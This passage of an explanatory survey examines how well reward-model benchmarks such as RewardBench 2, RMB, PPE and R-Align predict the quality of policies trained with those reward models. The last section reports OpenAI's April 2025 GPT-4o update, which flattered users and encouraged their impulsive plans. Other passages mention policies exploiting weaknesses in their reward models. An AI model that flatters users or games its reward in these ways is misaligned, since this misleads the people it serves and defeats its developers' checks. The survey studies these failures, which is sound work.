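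The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven evaluations. Factuality was the most predictive of the six domains, perhaps because factual errors spoil answers to many kinds of question. Scores on the Math domain predicted results in maths and coding especially well. Focus and Ties had lower correlations, but Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven evaluations directly tests those skills. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict, but they also had less in common with results on the other evaluations.

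A correlation of 0.87 is high partly because the 113 reward models ranged from very poor to very good. Suppose that each extra benchmark point adds b points to the downstream result on average, and that unrelated influences scatter the results with a standard deviation of e. If the benchmark scores of the models in the study have a standard deviation of s, then

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{b\,s}{\sqrt{b^2 s^2 + e^2}}$$

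Suppose 10 benchmark points correspond to 2 downstream points (b = 0.2), and the downstream variation that the benchmark doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 2 (e = 2). In a group of models whose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 20, the correlation is 0.89. In a group with a standard deviation of 5, it is 0.45, even though each benchmark point still corresponds to 0.2 downstream points. A developer choosing between several leading reward models is comparing scores that are close together, as in the second group.

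Malik and colleagues' own data show the effect. They published both kinds of score for 17 of the reward models, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three models trained on reversed labels. A benchmark with that correlation is still useful, but relying on it can lead to serious mistakes. One reward model scored 67.1 on RewardBench 2 and its picks averaged 50.0 on the seven evaluations, while another scored 60.0 and its picks averaged 53.6.

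The correlation also depends on the policy, the model that writes the 16 replies. The researchers tried stronger chat models, but these answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reply made little difference, and results on one evaluation no longer correlated with results on another. They therefore kept the weaker model. The correlation of 0.87 describes selection among replies of very uneven quality, and a developer with a strong policy might see a much weaker correlation.

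### RMB: lists with one winner

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed *RMB* to be closer to best-of-N selection. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios for helpfulness, such as fixing bugs or summarising a text, and 12 for harmlessness, such as privacy and self-harm. The prompts come mainly from WildChat, and 14 language models wrote the replies. There are about 17,000 pairs and 3,800 lists. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model gets a list right only if it scores the winner above every loser.

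GPT-4 labeled the replies. For each prompt, it listed up to five features that a good answer should have, then rated each reply from 1 to 5 according to how many it had. For harmlessness, it considered whether a reply refused or complied, and also judged which of two harmless replies was better. In a sample, human annotators agreed with its labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. The labels are therefore closer to ordinary preference data than to pairs in which one reply has a known bug.

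To validate RMB, Zhou and colleagues had reward models choose the best of five replies, which came from one language model in some runs and from five different models in others. They then compared the reward models' rankings on RMB with the quality of their choices on MixEval-Hard, Arena-Hard and AdvBench, which test hard questions, helpfulness and resistance to attacks. RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results across these tests. Its lists of replies generally predicted the results better than its pairs did, and RewardBench predicted them poorly.

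Some of that advantage comes from the lists' task being nearly the same as the validation task, which should make them better predictors than pairs. Arena-Hard also normally uses a GPT-4 judge, so a reward model with preferences similar to GPT-4's could do well on both the benchmark and the outcome. Zhou and colleagues left LLM judges out of the validation. They also did not train any policies, because they considered policy training too slow and unstable.

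They also report that it is hard for a reward model to be good at both helpfulness and harmlessness, citing a correlation of −0.57 between the top ten models' rankings on the two. But selecting only the top ten could produce a negative correlation even without a real trade-off, because a model that is weak on one can reach the top ten only if it is strong on the other. Across all 19 models in the main results, the accuracies on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs have a correlation of about 0.70.

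### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their own reward models to train policies with PPO. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from Tulu's preference data. Before PPO, this model averaged 54.1 over nine evaluations. Ai2 had already trained the same model with DPO on the preference data used to train most of the reward models, and that version averages 60.3.

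| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from a Tulu model, with training data that included Tulu's prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from a Tulu model, but trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

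(The last two columns average different sets of evaluations, so a drop from one to the other means nothing.)

The benchmark scores of the nine reward models in the first row span nearly 19 points, but the policies trained with them ended up within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. The differences between the policies are probably noise, since two of the nine reward models had the same listed settings and their policies still differed by 0.8 points.

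The three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and picked the best replies, yet the policies trained with them hardly improved. The one with the top score, 72.6, raised its policy's average by only 0.4 points. The size of the loss is surprising because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B share a base model and differ only in later training. The two reward models that had never seen Tulu's prompts did better, but worse than all nine in the first row.

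The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results depends almost entirely on which reward models the calculation includes. It is 0.72 for all 17 and −0.72 without the three trained on reversed labels. Developers can use the benchmark to rule out a terrible reward model. Among the other 14, however, higher scores tended to go with worse policies, because the highest-scoring models were the ones that did not match the policy being trained.

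RewardBench and RM-Bench had the same problem. Both also put the three Llama-based reward models first.

Malik and colleagues don't explain why a mismatch does so much damage. Low reward variance is one possible cause, but they did not report the variance. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap. They also trained only one policy. To show that the mismatch causes the gap, rather than a general weakness of Llama-based reward models in PPO, they would need to train a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model as well.

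The researchers kept the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs. If a policy improved and then collapsed as it learned to exploit the reward model, only its peak would count. This may partly explain why the nine results are so close. A developer who trained longer, without evaluations to show when to stop, might find larger differences between the same reward models.

### Taking the recipe instead of the checkpoint

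Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the preference data and training settings used for the top reward model on the leaderboard and apply them to a model from their own policy's lineage, rather than download the top model and train on its scores.

Two of the 17 reward models illustrate the advice. Both were trained for one epoch on the combined Tulu and Skywork data at the same learning rate. The one built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.6 on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it reached 54.5. The one built from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy's own starting point, scored 68.0, and the policy trained with it reached 60.4. A developer who chose the first model for its higher benchmark score would have ended up with a policy about six points worse, but could have avoided that loss by applying the same recipe to Tulu 3 8B SFT.

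The advice is less useful for choosing between recipes. Among the nine well-matched reward models, high-scoring recipes did not produce better policies than mediocre-scoring ones. Adding the Skywork data, for example, raised scores on RewardBench 2 but made no visible difference after PPO. For best-of-N selection, where the reward model doesn't need to match the policy, Malik and colleagues consider the benchmark a reasonable guide for choosing ready-made models.

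### Policies ranked by people

In most of these studies, automatic tests or other models grade the results. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people vote on the trained policies instead. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts.

The human-preference part contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, in which 6,120 users voted on replies from 20 language models in more than 121 languages. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and following exact instructions. Each prompt comes with 32 replies from a single language model, automatically checked for correctness. The researchers discarded most prompts that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong. The model made the errors itself, so a reward model can't succeed by spotting deliberate alterations.

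Frick and colleagues calculated 12 metrics. One is ranking accuracy, measured against the users' votes or the correctness labels. Others combine the reward model's preferences into a ranking of the 20 language models and compare it with the users' ranking, or measure how clearly the reward model separates the language models, using the methods from Arena-Hard. On the correctness part, they also had each reward model pick the best of K replies, for every K from 1 to 32. If a reward model's picks are right 60% of the time at best, with eight replies, and 52% of the time with 32, its peak is 60% and its end score is 52%. Many reward models declined in this way on coding, as some did on maths in Kim and colleagues' tests.

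To see which metrics matter, the researchers used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct nine times, each time with a different reward model. Llama wrote 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. For each training pair, the chosen reply was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected reply was one of the others, picked by a randomly drawn rank. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models.

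| Reward model | Accuracy on users' votes | Rank correlation for 20 language models | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
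| *No further training* | – | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, so on the standard Elo scale users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

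Accuracy on users' votes predicted the Arena scores best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. The rank correlations for the 20 language models had almost no predictive value. For example, of the reward models in the table, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the language models most like users did but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. Its errors largely averaged out in the ranking, but in training each error becomes an incorrect example.

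On the correctness part, the best-of-K measures predicted the results less well than accuracy and a related measure of how well scores separate right replies from wrong ones. Maths was the most predictive subject. Frick and colleagues think the best-of-K measures might matter more with other training methods, because DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, so the policy has less chance to find ones that the reward model overrates.

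Using DPO probably also made accuracy a better predictor of results. The reward model only decides which reply is chosen and which is rejected, so the size of the gap between their scores has no effect, and neither does reward variance. The experiment is close to best-of-16 selection followed by training on the selected replies, and other studies have also found that accuracy predicts results best in selection.

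A reward model's weakest category may be more informative than its average. When the researchers summarised each model by its lower category scores instead of its average, the correlation for accuracy rose from 0.77 to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. This is plausible, but the increase is far too small to confirm it with only nine models.

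In fact, nine models can't pin down the main result either. With a correlation of 0.77, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The two Athene reward models also carry much of the relationship. Calculated from the overall accuracies and Arena scores in the table, the correlation is 0.71 with them and 0.28 without them. (Frick and three of the benchmark's other developers had also helped to develop Athene. The votes were blind, so this can't have biased them.)

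The votes in the benchmark and the votes on the policies come from the same website, whose users seem to like long answers. A baseline that picks the longer reply agreed with 59.8% of the votes, beating three of the nine reward models. When Frick and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for style, the correlations fell slightly for the human-preference part and stayed the same for the correctness part. Accuracy on these votes therefore partly predicts how well a policy's style will suit these users.

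RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues had chosen popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so the nine models' scores could differ only slightly. The negative correlation suggests that differences near the top of RewardBench no longer meant much by late 2024, but it is no evidence that RewardBench would mislead a developer choosing from a wider range of models.

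PPE's success at predicting DPO results did not extend to the PPO experiment on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues also tested their 17 reward models on PPE. The three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct agreed with about 63% of the users' votes, as many as the best of the well-matched models, and had the highest accuracy on the correctness part. Policies trained with these three were still worse than those trained with any of the nine well-matched reward models.

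### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Accuracy may also fail to predict training results because reward models often reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *R-Align* with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a reply. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, and the other is a cold paragraph about the biology of anxiety. An ordinary benchmark marks a reward model correct even if it picks the sympathetic reply for its bullet points, but a policy trained on that model's verdicts may learn to write more bullet points.

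Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on a version of RewardBench 2 split into pairs, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human votes. Lai and colleagues used each to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

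To check the reasons, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every pair. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several human annotators. For the other two benchmarks, it saw only the official label and worked out a justification. Gemini 3 Pro then judged whether each reward model had identified the same decisive difference between the replies. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching reason:

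$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason})$$

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave a wrong reason for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, so its fidelity score was 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%. Qwen3-14B gave a wrong reason for 40.0% of its correct verdicts, and its fidelity score was 44.5%.

Lai and colleagues also trained new reward models with two methods. One rewarded only correct verdicts, and the other, R-Align, also required the reason for the verdict to match the reference.

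| Reward model | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with a wrong reason | Fidelity | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
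| Qwen3-14B, trained with R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

The first three columns of figures are for HelpSteer3. The last is an average over eight tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and chat. The policy averaged 53.9 on these tests before training, and most of the improvement came in chat. All six trained policies scored below the original 67.6 on AIME25, a mathematics competition. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward model that learned from verdicts scored 58.3, the lowest of the six, while the one trained with the R-Align reward model of the same size scored 64.2.

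Across these six reward models and RRM-32B, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the policies' results, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.95. The correlations for accuracy and fidelity were 0.38 and 0.92 on RewardBench 2, and 0.22 and 0.96 on the PPE votes.

With only seven models, one failure can change the correlations a lot. Without RRM-32B, the correlation on HelpSteer3 is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Both then look like good predictors, and six models are too few to tell which is better. The case for checking reasons therefore rests mainly on RRM-32B's collapse, which could not be predicted from accuracy, and on the comparison between the two training methods. There, R-Align improved the policy by about two points at both sizes while accuracy hardly changed.

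In this experiment, PPO used only the reward model's verdict. The policy got +1 if the reward model preferred its reply to a fixed reply from another model and −1 if not, with a penalty for excessive length. The policy never received the reward model's written reasons, so they are useful only as evidence of what the verdicts depend on. That evidence may be unreliable, because a model can give reasons that differ from the actual basis for its verdict.

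The reference explanations are another weak point, because two people can prefer the same reply for different good reasons, but the fidelity score counts only reasons that match the reference. Lai and colleagues respond that strong models rarely disagree with the references, which would be unlikely if many pairs had several good explanations. They also had people check 53 of Gemini's judgements on HelpSteer3 and found close agreement, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90. That check covers the matching step, not the quality of the references. It also doesn't show how well the method works on the other two benchmarks, where Gemini had no human comments to use.

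### When users approve of the wrong behaviour

Developers sometimes learn only after a release that their tests missed a problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and in May published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

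The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the version because of the positive results. The trial relied on users' approval, as does a reward based on user ratings, so it was not an independent check on that reward. Casper and colleagues had pointed out this weakness in 2023.

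The account concerns a single update, and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI made several changes at once and did not publish a comparison that removed them one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the user ratings contributed. The offline evaluations also tested the finished policy, not the reward models behind it, so outsiders can't tell from this episode whether a reward model benchmark would have revealed the problem. A benchmark could have done so only if it included pairs in which the more agreeable reply was worse, and if OpenAI had tested the combined reward on them instead of each signal separately.
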